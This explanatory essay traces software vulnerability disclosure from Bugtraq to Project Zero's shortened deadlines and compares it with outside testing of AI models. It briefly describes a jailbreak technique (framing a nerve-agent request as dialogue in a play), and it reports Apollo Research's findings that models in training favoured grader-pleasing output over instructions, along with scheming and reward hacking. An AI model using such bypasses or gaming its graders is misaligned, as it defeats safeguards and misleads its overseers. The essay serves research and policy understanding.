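# The Threat to Publish: Full Disclosure of Software Flaws and the Leverage of AI Evaluators

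## Software flaws, dangerous AI capabilities and the people who report them

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a security flaw in software, usually first to the company that makes the software and later to the public. The hardest question is what the person who found the flaw can do if the company knows about the danger and does nothing. In the 1990s, security researchers responded by publishing their findings on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. Outside testers of AI models now face the same question. They may find that a model can help someone make a weapon, that a certain wording gets past its refusals, or that it misleads its users. They too depend on a company to act on their report.

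### Vulnerability, exploit and patch

Suppose a company sells web-shop software that several thousand small retailers run on their own servers. After a purchase, the customer sees a receipt at a web address ending in an order number. A curious customer changes the last digit and gets a stranger's receipt, which shows the stranger's name and home address. The software checks that the order exists but not whether it belongs to the person requesting the receipt.

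That missing check is a vulnerability. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled flaw reports since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviour that let someone violate an explicit or implied security policy. The shop-software company probably never wrote down a rule that customers may not read each other's receipts, but everyone concerned would agree that it applies.

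An exploit is code or instructions for taking advantage of a vulnerability. Here, a ten-line script would be enough to count upward from order number 1 and save every receipt it finds. For a flaw this simple, a sentence of instructions works nearly as well. People write exploits to steal, but also to prove that a flaw is real, since a working demonstration is harder for a company to doubt than a written report.

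The patch is the change that removes the vulnerability, in this case a line or two comparing the logged-in customer with the name on the order. The vendor, the company that makes and maintains the software, can write it in an afternoon. CERT/CC distinguishes a product from its instances, the copies running somewhere, and each retailer's copy stays vulnerable until the retailer installs the patch. If the vendor ran all the shops on its own machines, one change would fix the flaw for everyone.

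### Secrecy, full disclosure and coordinated disclosure

The curious customer now knows something that the vendor, the retailers and the thieves may not. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* lists five philosophies for handling such knowledge, but two are variations on the others, which leaves three main choices.

Under secrecy, only a small circle of people knows about the flaw, sometimes bound by a non-disclosure agreement. CERT/CC remarks that vendors sometimes prefer this. The vendor may still write a patch, but retailers who don't know that it closes a security hole have little reason to install it quickly. Secrecy also doesn't stop a thief who thinks to try changing an order number.

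Full disclosure means publishing the details of the flaw, whether or not a patch exists. In its purest form, the finder includes a working exploit and gives the vendor less than a day's warning, or none. The retailers learn at once that they are exposed and can take the receipt page offline, but the thieves learn of the flaw at the same time.

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw reports it to the vendor before making it public. In the idealized process that CERT/CC describes, the vendor confirms the flaw and says when a patch will be ready. The finder may test the patch, and the two sides exchange drafts of what they plan to publish. Both publish on an agreed day, with the fix available. They often withhold the exploit and other technical details at first, to give users time to install the patch before attackers work out those details.

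Some finders announce a disclosure deadline instead of negotiating one, and will publish on that date even if no patch exists. Many people still call this practice "responsible" disclosure, but CERT/CC avoids the term because people disagree about what it means. Vendors think it is irresponsible to publish a flaw before there is a patch, while finders say the same of leaving it unpatched for so long.

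Official guidance favours coordinated disclosure. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) tells software makers to set up such a programme and to avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guide with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts. The guide also treats delay as a risk. Attackers may find the same flaw independently before it is disclosed, and a leak becomes more likely as more people learn of it.

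But coordination works only if both the finder and the vendor are willing. When a vendor stops answering, finders commonly publish on their own. CERT/CC doesn't object to this, and recommends only that finders send the vendor a draft first.

### Who tests AI models from outside

A third-party evaluator is a person or organization that tests an AI model from outside the developer, the company that makes the model. The evaluator gets access to some version of the model, gives it tasks, reads what it did and reports the results. The tasks might be laboratory questions, software to break into, or a long programming job where the model could cheat. OpenAI has worked with outside testers since the launch of GPT-4. It also asks some of them to review its testing methods, and invites specialists to try a model on real tasks from their fields.

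The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models, describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and considers the science too young to give confident assurance that a system is safe. Finding no problems in a system therefore doesn't certify its safety, and evaluators learn much more from finding a problem than from finding none.

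The field is small, and its members specialise. METR, a nonprofit, measures what models can do on their own over long tasks, and has begun to examine how developers use models internally. In November 2026 it reported on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its model development. The report worried people in the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), because it bears on how close companies are to having AI build its successors unaided. Apollo Research looks for scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as AI models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, studies behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by gaming the test instead of doing the task. SecureBio tests whether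 models could help someone misuse biology, and whether the safeguards against that work.

The American counterpart of UK AISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). That month, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. By November it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). At that point it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

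### Invited evaluators and outsiders

How an evaluator gets access to a model matters as much as who the evaluator is. Some developers invite evaluators to test a model before release. Other evaluators need no invitation because they test models that are already on sale or that anyone can download.

METR evaluates models both in partnership with developers and without their involvement. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026, twelve marked as partnerships with a developer and three as having no company involvement. The three cover Chinese models, from DeepSeek and the Qwen family, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. NIST reports that the US centre has also evaluated several of DeepSeek's models.

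An invited evaluator sees things that an outsider cannot. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early versions of o3 as well as the launch candidates. SecureBio asks for copies without safety filters or safety training, alongside a version close to the public release. The US centre often receives models with safeguards weakened or removed. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning.

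But developers have usually invited outside evaluators late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release, although some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the developer is using the model in-house. Developers have begun to respond by having evaluators work on their premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as the first participants. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to check whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour.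 Transluce adds that its access does not compare with an employee's. These evaluators' contracts determine what they may publish.

An outside tester gets the same finished model as any customer, with its safeguards switched on. If the model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester cannot easily tell whether it lacks the ability or its safeguards blocked the answer. Downloadable models are the exception, because a tester who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing and then test what it can do.

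In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel reserve the term "third-party" for researchers with no contractual tie to the developer. They call the developer's own staff first-party evaluators and its contractors second-party. By these definitions, much of the work by the organisations above would be second-party or fall in a grey area that Longpre and Appel acknowledge. Common usage is looser, and METR describes its partnerships with developers as pilots of third-party evaluation.

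### Three kinds of AI finding

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would seriously help someone cause large-scale harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. A typical finding would be that a model with its filters off can guide a person with modest training through the laboratory steps where such people usually fail. The important measure is what evaluators call uplift, which is how much more the model helps than a search engine and a textbook. Methods for measuring uplift are still unsettled. NIST asked for public comment on draft guidance only in November, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). A month earlier, the company Scale AI had released DualChem, a set of tests meant to help government agencies judge the risk from models in chemistry, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

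A safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, is a way to get a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to synthesize a nerve agent, but give the same steps when asked to write them as dialogue in a play about a chemist. The finding is the wording that worked, or the general technique behind it. How much a bypass matters depends on what the model can do without the safeguard. If it can't describe a working synthesis, the bypass only produces incorrect instructions.

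A behavioural flaw is a model's tendency to act in ways its developer and users did not want, without anyone attacking it. Deception is the obvious example, but a better documented one comes from joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and a grader scores the attempts. Apollo Research reports that as this training went on, models could increasingly favour what seemed likely to score well with the grader over the user's instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership.

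Only the safeguard bypass resembles a software vulnerability. It lets someone violate the developer's policy that the model must refuse certain requests, which is very close to CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability. The wording of the bypass works like an exploit, because one person can find it and pass it to another, who can use it without understanding why it works. The developer can also apply something like a patch, by training the model against the trick or putting a filter in front of the model, without changing the rest of the product.

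AI flaws differ from other software flaws in ways that affect how they are reported. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so Longpre and Appel want reports of such flaws to state how often the bad output appears. A trick that works on one company's model also often works on others. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a shared reporting form, that the finder of such a flaw has to notify each affected company separately. In an extreme case, CERT/CC had no single vendor to contact when it issued a notice that any classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, the standard method, can be fooled by specially altered inputs.

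Behavioural flaws fit less well. They count as flaws in the broad sense that Longpre and colleagues use, since deceiving a user breaks a safety policy even when there is no attacker. But they have no equivalent of an exploit, and adding a missing line of code won't fix a model that misleads people in some settings but not others.

A dangerous capability differs even more from the flaw in the shop software. The software's makers never intended it to show strangers' receipts, but a model that correctly answers hard questions about viruses is doing what its developer trained it to do, and a vaccine researcher may be paying for those answers. Longpre and colleagues' term "hazard", meaning conditions that may lead to harm, suits such a capability better than "flaw".

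## How publication became a threat that vendors had to answer

In the early 1990s, many of the computers on the internet ran Unix, an operating system that Sun, IBM and other companies each sold in their own version. An administrator who found a security hole in one of these systems could report it to the vendor, or to CERT/CC, which would pass it on. Luening (2000) reported for the news site CNET that, until October 2000, CERT/CC did not disclose flaws that vendors had yet to patch. A vendor could therefore keep a hole out of public view by not fixing it.

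Specialists traded details mostly among themselves. According to the security company Duo's timeline, *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*, members of an exclusive mailing list, Zardoz, began discussing new bugs in 1989, though the more nervous ones only hinted at what they had found. Some argued that the list was useful only if everyone explained in detail how to exploit a hole, while others worried that those explanations would reach the wrong people. The last recorded issue of Zardoz is from 1991, and administrators outside the list had little to replace it.

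### A public list for unpatched holes

Scott Chasin started the mailing list Bugtraq on 5 November 1993 in response to what many saw as the failings of existing channels, particularly CERT/CC. Anyone could join, and the rule was to publish flaws regardless of what the vendor did about them. In February 1994 an administrator on another list agreed that CERT/CC was the wrong place to take a live security problem and gave the others the address for joining Bugtraq. The welcome message to new subscribers (Bugtraq 1995) promised "detailed" discussion of Unix security holes, including how to exploit and fix them. The list had 2,500 subscribers by May 1995 and more than 40,000 by February 2000. A single post could reach a vendor's customers, its competitors and people who wanted to break into its systems, all on the same day.

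Subscribers argued from the start about whether this was wise. In November 1994 one of them, Bennett Todd, wrote that vendors disliked it because they by and large didn't really support their operating systems, so they preferred that only they and hard-core burglars know the exploitation details. Walmsley (1994), in *Re: full disclosure*, replied that many more people than that already knew. That exchange already contains most of the later case for full disclosure. Secrecy suits a vendor that doesn't want to do the work, and if attackers know about the flaw anyway, publishing it harms users less than it seems to.

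Nobody could show how often attackers already knew about a flaw, so the argument kept coming back. In December 1994, Hartman offered in *full-disclosure list* (1994) to set up a separate list for the argument, as Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, had also suggested. Hartman wanted to gauge interest first, to avoid a list where a hundred people on one side ganged up on five on the other.

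Elias Levy, who used the name Aleph One, became moderator of the Bugtraq mailing list in June 1996. *Usage guidelines for BUGTRAQ* (Aleph One, 1996), the list's charter, invited exploit programs and scripts as well as patches and workarounds. It also welcomed members' experiences of dealing with vendors, so a company that dismissed a report could expect the list to hear about that too. Levy later recalled that vendors weren't making any patches in those years, and that members had to work out how to fix the software themselves.

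Levy was less extreme than the list's reputation suggested. If a vendor responded and made an honest effort to fix the flaw, Levy preferred that the finder keep quiet until the patch was ready, then publish the details alongside it. Levy saw no point in withholding the details after that, because attackers could work out the flaw by taking the patch apart, and only defenders would be left without the information.

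By 1999 some vendors had security staff, while others still didn't understand what a security report meant. Antonomasia (1999), in *full disclosure and vendor education*, gave a sample exchange in which a customer reports a buffer overrun (a flaw in which overlong input spills into memory it shouldn't reach) in a program that runs with full control of the machine. The supplier thanks the customer for their interest and says it is not aware of any security issues with its "industry-leading product". Antonomasia saw the public archive as something to show such suppliers, though nobody could make them think. Antonomasia also conceded that Spafford had a valid point about telling the public of a dangerous bug before telling the supplier.

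### Finders who meant it and finders who didn't

Finders could bargain with the prospect of a Bugtraq post, but only if the vendor believed the post would appear. In mid-1998 a small security company called RepSec told Sun Microsystems about several holes in Solaris, Sun's version of Unix, and proposed to publish the details in two weeks. Sun asked for at least a month. RepSec didn't publish on its proposed date, and according to RepSec's side, Sun then asked for one delay after another. After a little more than two months, a RepSec customer lost patience and posted the details on Bugtraq. Sun released a patch within days.

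A year later eEye, another young security company, found a serious hole in Microsoft's web server and gave Microsoft a week. Microsoft wanted longer, but eEye published on schedule, and Microsoft released its patch at about the same time. Firas Bushnaq of eEye said that Microsoft's response time afterwards fell from days to hours. These are only two accounts, both from finders, though they fit what other finders were noticing. Microsoft was also building up its security response in those years for other reasons.

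Weld Pond was a member of the L0pht, a group of hackers who broke into software to study it and published what they learned. In *Do security holes demand full disclosure?*, an article written after the DEF CON hacking conference of 2000, Weld Pond had no doubt that some problems would have stayed unfixed for many months if the discoverer had not been about to publish the details. Weld Pond had talked to researchers who never intended to go public, and vendors treated them very differently from the L0pht. Microsoft and Lotus had recently been fixing the flaws the L0pht reported in as little as two weeks.

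That comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the threat, since both groups of researchers reported flaws to software vendors and differed in what they would do if ignored. But the L0pht was also famous, and a vendor might have read its reports more carefully for that reason alone.

Weld Pond didn't think publication could fix everything. It did not make programmers test their work, and the same kinds of mistakes turned up in one product after another. It also did not get patches onto people's machines, because most users who heard about a flaw didn't realize they had to do anything themselves.

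### From a threat to a rule

Each of these finders had picked a date and negotiated over it. Around 2000, finders began to write down their terms in advance. According to Duo's timeline, a hacker group called the Nomad Mobile Research Centre had a policy in 1999 that offered vendors a month's notice for the most serious problems and a week to respond to the rest.

A researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy went further with RFPolicy, posted on Bugtraq in 2000 for any finder to adopt. Vendors whose flaws appeared on the list had been complaining that nobody gave them a chance, or appealing to an unwritten standard for how many days' warning they deserved. RFPolicy set a written standard. According to Duo's summary of its second version, a vendor had five working days to reply to the person who reported the flaw, and the policy encouraged the finder to publish if the vendor didn't. The vendor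 could take longer to produce a patch as long as it stayed in contact.

CERT/CC's change of policy mattered more, because its reluctance to disclose flaws had helped bring about Bugtraq. On 3 October 2000 CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq that it would disclose every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. The policy applied to reports from 9 October. CERT/CC could publish sooner if attackers were already using a flaw or the danger was especially serious. It would wait longer if the repair meant changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system, and it would negotiate other dates with vendors where necessary.

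After the 45 days, CERT/CC would publish a description of the flaw and credit the finder, but it would not distribute exploits. In its experience, few people could benefit from an exploit compared with the number that malicious users would harm. It promised not to surprise vendors, and to publish their side if they disagreed with its assessment.

CERT/CC said it set a deadline because, without responsible disclosure by somebody, people who discover flaws often feel they have no choice but to publish "in an attempt to coerce the vendors into addressing the problem". It offered to apply that pressure itself, on a fixed schedule and without the exploit code. This helped finders like RepSec, because a vendor can wear down a small company that wants to stay on good terms but is less likely to wear down an institution that routinely publishes on day 45.

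Some people opposed giving vendors any advance notice of a flaw. In April 2001, in *It's becoming obvious that*, a thread on the Usenet discussion network, Stromberg (2001) predicted worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) carrying exploits for many systems at once, and warned that even vendors with automatic patching might not keep up. D. J. Bernstein, a mathematician known for writing unusually secure mail software, answered that the vendors deserved to panic. Bernstein argued that immediate publication with a working exploit punished programmers for bad code and drove away their users, which would make the programmers more careful next time, and that a week's notice only shielded them.

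Others in the thread objected that the punishment fell on the wrong people. Users, who had done nothing, would be the first victims, and much of the software came from unpaid volunteers who might stop releasing it. Richard Hamilton objected instead that Bernstein was throwing away the finder's leverage. A blackmailer, he argued, doesn't begin by advertising all the dirt. "It's the _threat_" that gets results, Hamilton wrote, and carrying it out now and then only shows that the finder isn't bluffing.

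Hamilton then sketched terms that look much like a modern disclosure policy. A vendor would get a week if nobody was known to be using the flaw. If attackers already had it, the public would get a warning immediately and the exploit a week later. Vendors with a bad record might not get that week. Nobody should release an exploit just before a weekend or a holiday, when the people who had to deal with it would be at home.

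Bernstein hoped publication would change how people wrote the next program, while Hamilton wanted a patch for the current one. A grace period weakens publication as a deterrent to future carelessness, but it makes the threat of publication useful for getting a patch, because the vendor still has something to gain by acting. The deadlines that CERT/CC and later finders adopted follow Hamilton's reasoning.

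### The revolt against "information anarchy"

Opposition to full disclosure had been growing too. In the summer of 2000 Marcus Ranum, who ran a security company, told the Black Hat conference that researchers should keep vulnerabilities secret and stop writing tools to exploit them. Ranum wanted to stop "script kiddies", who attack systems with other people's tools, and likened hacking to amateur terrorism. Weld Pond replied that silence would reduce the number of script kiddies but give an advantage to attackers who could find their own flaws or pay for them. Those attackers could then count on a flaw staying useful for many months.

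In 2001 the Code Red worm attacked machines running Microsoft's web server and compromised 359,104 of them in less than 14 hours, according to the count that Duo cites. The Nimda worm followed, spreading by email, browser and network. That October Scott Culp, the manager of Microsoft's security response centre, published an essay called "It's Time to End Information Anarchy". He blamed the epidemic on researchers who published complete details and sample exploits, and told them to stop supplying "blueprints for building these weapons".

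That November, Microsoft followed the essay by announcing a coalition with five security companies, as Poulsen (2001) reported in *Microsoft Reveals Anti-Disclosure Plan* for the news site SecurityFocus. For 30 days after first announcing a flaw, members would publish only a vague description, without demonstration code or an explanation of how to exploit it. They could release more detail after that. They also planned to draft an industry-wide standard and submit it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical rules. Supporters expected to use an approved standard to press other researchers to comply.

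During those 30 days, however, members could give the full details to law enforcement, bodies that protect infrastructure, clients who had signed non-disclosure agreements, and one another. Levy, who had just stepped down as Bugtraq's moderator, called the result an "information cartel", in which security companies would look better to their customers because they knew about attacks that the public didn't. Levy had an interest of his own, as chief technology officer of SecurityFocus, which owned Bugtraq and published Poulsen's article.

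Marc Maiffret, a founder of eEye, thought the plan would spare Microsoft embarrassment and let the coalition brand anyone who did things differently as irresponsible. He said eEye already waited to give vendors a chance to make patches, but it would not hold back technical details. Administrators often needed those details to defend their own networks. A reader commenting under the article asked what would force Microsoft to patch these holes if nobody published exploits.

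The plan's chief architect was Chris Wysopal, research director at the security company @Stake, who until shortly before had been better known as Weld Pond. A year earlier, Wysopal had said that the threat of detailed publication got flaws fixed. Wysopal now wanted a standard that would be as strict for vendors as for researchers, with timetables for vendors' replies. The coalition and its opponents disagreed mainly about exploit code and who should see it first. The coalition still expected flaws to be made public, and most of its opponents were willing to warn vendors beforehand.

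Culp had a point about exploit code. At Black Hat in 2002, the researcher David Litchfield demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's database server. The Slammer worm later used the same weakness and, according to Duo, infected 75,000 victims within minutes. Litchfield realized that the worm's author might have used the published code as a template, and came to think that releasing such code sometimes did more harm than good. A vendor can verify a flaw from a private demonstration, so the threat to publish does not always require an exploit that anyone can run.

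In July 2002, *New security mailing list.. full-disclosure* (2002) announced a rival to Bugtraq. The founders recalled that Chasin's list had stood for "immediate and full dissemination" of security issues. They felt that it had since changed for the worse, and promised a list with no moderator.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier defended publication on broader grounds in 2005, after Cisco tried to suppress a conference talk about attacking its routers. In the passage that Duo quotes, Schneier argued that if companies can suppress information about flaws, they have no incentive to improve their security, and customers have less information when deciding what to buy. On this view, publication can cost a company that neglects security sales as well as embarrass it, because customers can switch to a more secure competitor.

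By 2010, nine years after Culp's essay, Microsoft had moved some way in the same direction. Its policy that year still favoured coordinated disclosure, but called for a public advisory with limited details if a vendor didn't respond.

### Project Zero's ninety days

In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team of researchers who look full-time for flaws in any company's software, including Google's. The team adopted a deadline because Google's researchers had been disappointed with coordinated disclosure, which let vendors set the date. They had practised it for more than a decade, but many fixes took over six months and some never came (Project Zero, 2019). Meanwhile, evidence was growing that attackers found or bought many of the same flaws that researchers were reporting.

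From then on, every report carried a notice that it would become public in 90 days, or in seven if attackers were already using the flaw. When the deadline arrives, the team opens the report in its public tracker, including the technical description, and labels it "Deadline-Exceeded". If a vendor declines to fix a flaw, the team publishes the report immediately, with the label "WontFix" and the team's view of the vendor's reasoning. It does so on the principle that there is no reason to keep a flaw secret if the vendor doesn't regard it as a security problem.

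By July 2025, Google had extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, design flaws in several manufacturers' processors, which Google published after 216 days.

Google's strictness caused a public quarrel in January 2015. It released the details of a Windows flaw after 90 days, although Microsoft had scheduled a patch for two days later and asked Google to wait. Microsoft complained that Google had kept to its timetable at the expense of Windows users. It is hard to see how publishing two days before the patch helped those users. The case for refusing to wait is that a finder who makes an exception for one large vendor will hear the same request from every other vendor, as RepSec did from Sun.

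Google nevertheless changed the rule on 13 February 2015, giving vendors up to 14 more days if they committed to delivering a patch within that time. Project Zero later described cases like Microsoft's as "awkward timing" and the extension as a reasonable compromise. Because the terms were the same for every vendor, the extension did not teach them that the deadline was negotiable.

Project Zero also answered the broader criticism that publishing an unfixed flaw endangers users. A modern attack usually combines several flaws, and a typical report covers only one. Turning that flaw into a working attack took a lot of additional skill and money, and anyone with those resources could have found a flaw of their own. This was a fair reply in 2019, but it depended on exploitation continuing to require that much skill and money.

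The team has also faced a complaint about fairness. Ian McKellar, a reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), pointed out that Google is not neutral, because it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. He also noted that half of the flaws then on the team's list were in Google's own products, and thought that holding Google to the same standard was critical to the team's credibility. The team's record by that test is respectable. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025), a public log of its reports, listed six that had passed their deadline without a fix. One concerned Samsung and five concerned Google's Android system and Pixel phones.

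### Shorter deadlines for AI-found flaws

Project Zero changed its terms several times but kept the 90-day deadline. From 2021 it held back the details for 30 days after a patch, to give users time to install it. Willis (2025) introduced a trial in which the team announces within about a week that a report exists. On 13 November 2026 Project Zero dropped the 90-day deadline. Silvanovich (2026) explained in *Policy and Disclosure* that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had made the old timetable "clearly insufficient".

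Silvanovich gave two reasons that concern attackers. Models help them find flaws faster, so attackers are now more likely to find the same flaw while the vendor is still working on it. Models also help them work out what a patch fixes, which Levy had described attackers doing by hand in the 1990s. This now takes so little time that Project Zero treats the gap between a patch and the first attack as zero. It therefore sees no point in withholding the details for a month after the patch, and thinks the delay may even give users a false sense of secrecy.

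The third reason is the team's workload. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one. Under the new policy, which it calls "Full X", it publishes each flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it and no longer allows a grace period. The team will still record whether the vendor has fixed the flaw, but this no longer affects the date. It keeps exceptions for flaws that attackers are already using, for details that someone else has made public, and for vendors that ask for earlier publication. It will also continue to make rare exceptions for cases like Spectre and Meltdown.

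This changes the bargain with vendors more than it might seem from the number of days. Before, users could expect 30 days to install a patch before the details appeared, whether the vendor delivered it on day 20 or day 85. Under a 90-day version of the new rule, they have 70 days in the first case and five in the second. A vendor's delay now leaves its own customers less time to protect themselves. But the vendor can no longer do anything to postpone publication, so the threat becomes less a conditional "fix this or we publish" and more a date to prepare for.

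The vendors that Project Zero consulted had three worries about cutting the time at once:

- Attackers would get unfixed flaws while vendors were still improving their processes.
- Vendors would rush to fix whatever had the shortest deadline, even if other people had reported worse flaws.
- Some vendors would decide that they couldn't meet the date and stop trying.

The last worry matters for any deadline, because a threat has no effect on behaviour if nobody can comply in time. Project Zero responded by shortening its deadline in steps, to 60 days and then to 30.

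Its own log shows how far vendors have to go. In early November it listed a time to fix for 57 reports from 2026, of which 38 had taken more than 30 days and 21 more than 60. These figures overstate the difficulty somewhat, because the vendors had 90 days and no particular reason to finish much sooner. Fix times also varied widely. The volunteers behind FreeType, a program that draws fonts, fixed one flaw the day they heard about it, while the chip designer Imagination took 101 days to fix one of its own.

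Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic, which acts as a finder by using its models to look for flaws in other people's software, also shortened its deadlines. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives the same main reason, the risk of rediscovery, which its researchers see happening more often as models improve. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a case in which outsiders independently found and published the same class of flaw, breaking an embargo within hours. No distribution of the affected software had a patch ready, and Microsoft's security team confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

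| Finder | Deadline in early December 2026 | Change already announced | If attackers are already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | None | Sooner, case by case |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 | 7 days |
| Anthropic | 90 days | For reports from 1 January 2027, 30 days for high and critical severity and 45 days for the rest | 7 days |

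CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still gives vendors 45 days before publication, as it did in 2000, and argues that a shorter period "won't realistically help the problem" because large organizations find even 45 days tough. For years this made CERT/CC one of the stricter finders, but if the others keep to their plans, it will be one of the more patient by 2028.

Project Zero and Anthropic agree about the danger but differ on the details of the remedy. Anthropic gives vendors longer to fix less severe flaws. Silvanovich thinks severity is a poor guide to when to publish, because it affects how much harm a flaw does, not how likely an attacker is to find it. Anthropic will also keep withholding full technical details after a patch, for 30 days instead of 45. If attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, that delay protects few people, though it may still help against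 attackers who lack the tools or patience.

Both organizations worry about how the pace will affect the people who write the fixes. Shepherd (2026) noted in *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* that the deadlines apply to open-source maintainers as well as companies. Many maintainers are volunteers, like those that posters in the 2001 Usenet thread had worried about. Anthropic says it will supply a patch or workaround with its reports where it can, and will agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. It will also work out a longer timetable with the vendor when a flaw is in critical infrastructure or a technical standard.

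When Anthropic announced its new deadlines, it acknowledged that it had left some high- and critical-severity flaws unpublished past its old 90-day limit. It gave the maintainers another 30 days, after which it intends to put the reports on its public dashboard.

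## Why the threat worked, and what the evidence shows

When a deadline arrives and the vendor has no patch, the finder has to decide again whether to publish. Anthropic faced this decision when its old 90-day limit passed, and it did not publish. A vendor that expects the finder to hesitate can treat the deadline as negotiable, as RepSec's account suggests Sun did in 1998.

The finders' experience suggests five conditions for a threat of publication to move a vendor that would otherwise leave a flaw alone:

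1. Publication would cost the vendor more than the patch.
2. If the vendor refuses, the finder would rather publish than stay silent.
3. A patch is possible.
4. Patching ends the threat.
5. The finder is free to publish.

### Where each condition can fail

Publication hurts a vendor mostly through its customers. In *Full Disclosure != Exploit Release* (2003), yossarian described checking how vendors handled security problems before buying their software. Investors react as well. Telang and Wattal (2007) found that a vendor lost about 0.6 per cent of its market value on average when a flaw became public, and more if it had no patch ready. But a vendor without competitors, or with customers who never read security news, may lose less from publication than it would spend on a patch.

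In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained what makes a threat believable. He strictly defined a threat as a declaration that you will do something you would clearly prefer not to do when the time comes. Announcing what you would want to do anyway is a warning, which is credible without special effort. To make a threat credible, people often have to commit themselves in advance, for instance by staking their reputation on carrying it out.

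Many people who found software flaws thought users were safer knowing about an unpatched flaw, and publishing also brought the finders fame and clients, so vendors had little reason to doubt their threats to publish. Google had less reason to follow through in January 2015, when it refused to wait two days for Microsoft's patch. The main thing it had to gain was its reputation with other vendors.

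For the threat to work, the vendor must also be able to comply. If a flaw is so deep in the design that only a rewrite would remove it, the vendor will face publication whatever it does, so it has little reason to attempt a fix.

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling pointed out that every threat carries a promise. Threatening to shoot someone if they take another step only works if they believe you won't shoot if they stop. Finders generally publish even after the vendor patches, but the announcement is then much less damaging because it comes with the fix and often with some credit for a quick response. If a finder made a new demand each time the vendor met one, the vendor would have less reason to meet the first.

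In the same book, Schelling argued that a threat meant to make someone act needs a deadline, or else "tomorrow never comes". Rockway (2004), a computer science student, made the same point on Bugtraq in *DJB's students release 44 \*nix software vulnerability advisories*, after D. J. Bernstein's students had published 44 flaws at once. Rockway compared a vendor that alone knows of a flaw to a student with a paper due "whenever". Putting the paper off is easier than writing it, and nothing bad happens to the student who does.

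A non-disclosure agreement, an employer or a court order can stop a finder who has every reason to publish, even when everything else needed for the threat is in place. A vendor that knows the finder is blocked can ignore the report as safely as if the finder were bluffing.

### A worked example

The shop software that shows strangers' receipts can illustrate how the conditions work together, using invented numbers. The vendor would spend 100 on writing and testing the patch and helping retailers install it. If the flaw stays secret and unpatched, the vendor loses 40 from the occasional angry retailer. If the flaw becomes public and the vendor leaves it unpatched, the vendor loses 300.

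The retailers and their customers have more at stake. If the flaw stays secret and unpatched, they lose 500, because a few thieves find it and collect addresses for years. If someone publishes it and the vendor then fixes it, they lose 350, because theft surges in the days before the patch and then stops.

Suppose first that the finder reports the flaw privately and makes no threat. The vendor would lose 100 by patching and 40 by doing nothing, so it does nothing. It ignores the users' loss of 500 because it doesn't bear that loss itself.

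Now suppose the finder gives the vendor a date for publication, and the vendor refuses to patch. If the finder stays silent, users lose 500. If the finder publishes, the vendor will lose 300 unless it spends 100 on the patch, so it patches, and users lose 350. A finder who cares about users will therefore publish. The vendor can predict this, and publication would cost it more than the 100 it can spend now, so it patches before the date. Thieves never get the instructions while the shops are still open to them, and users lose less than in either of the other cases.

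If the threat works, it does no harm, because the finder never has to carry it out. But it only works if the vendor believes it. If refusing to patch would cost the vendor the full 300 with publication and 40 without it, patching at a cost of 100 is cheaper once the vendor puts the chance of publication above about 23 per cent.

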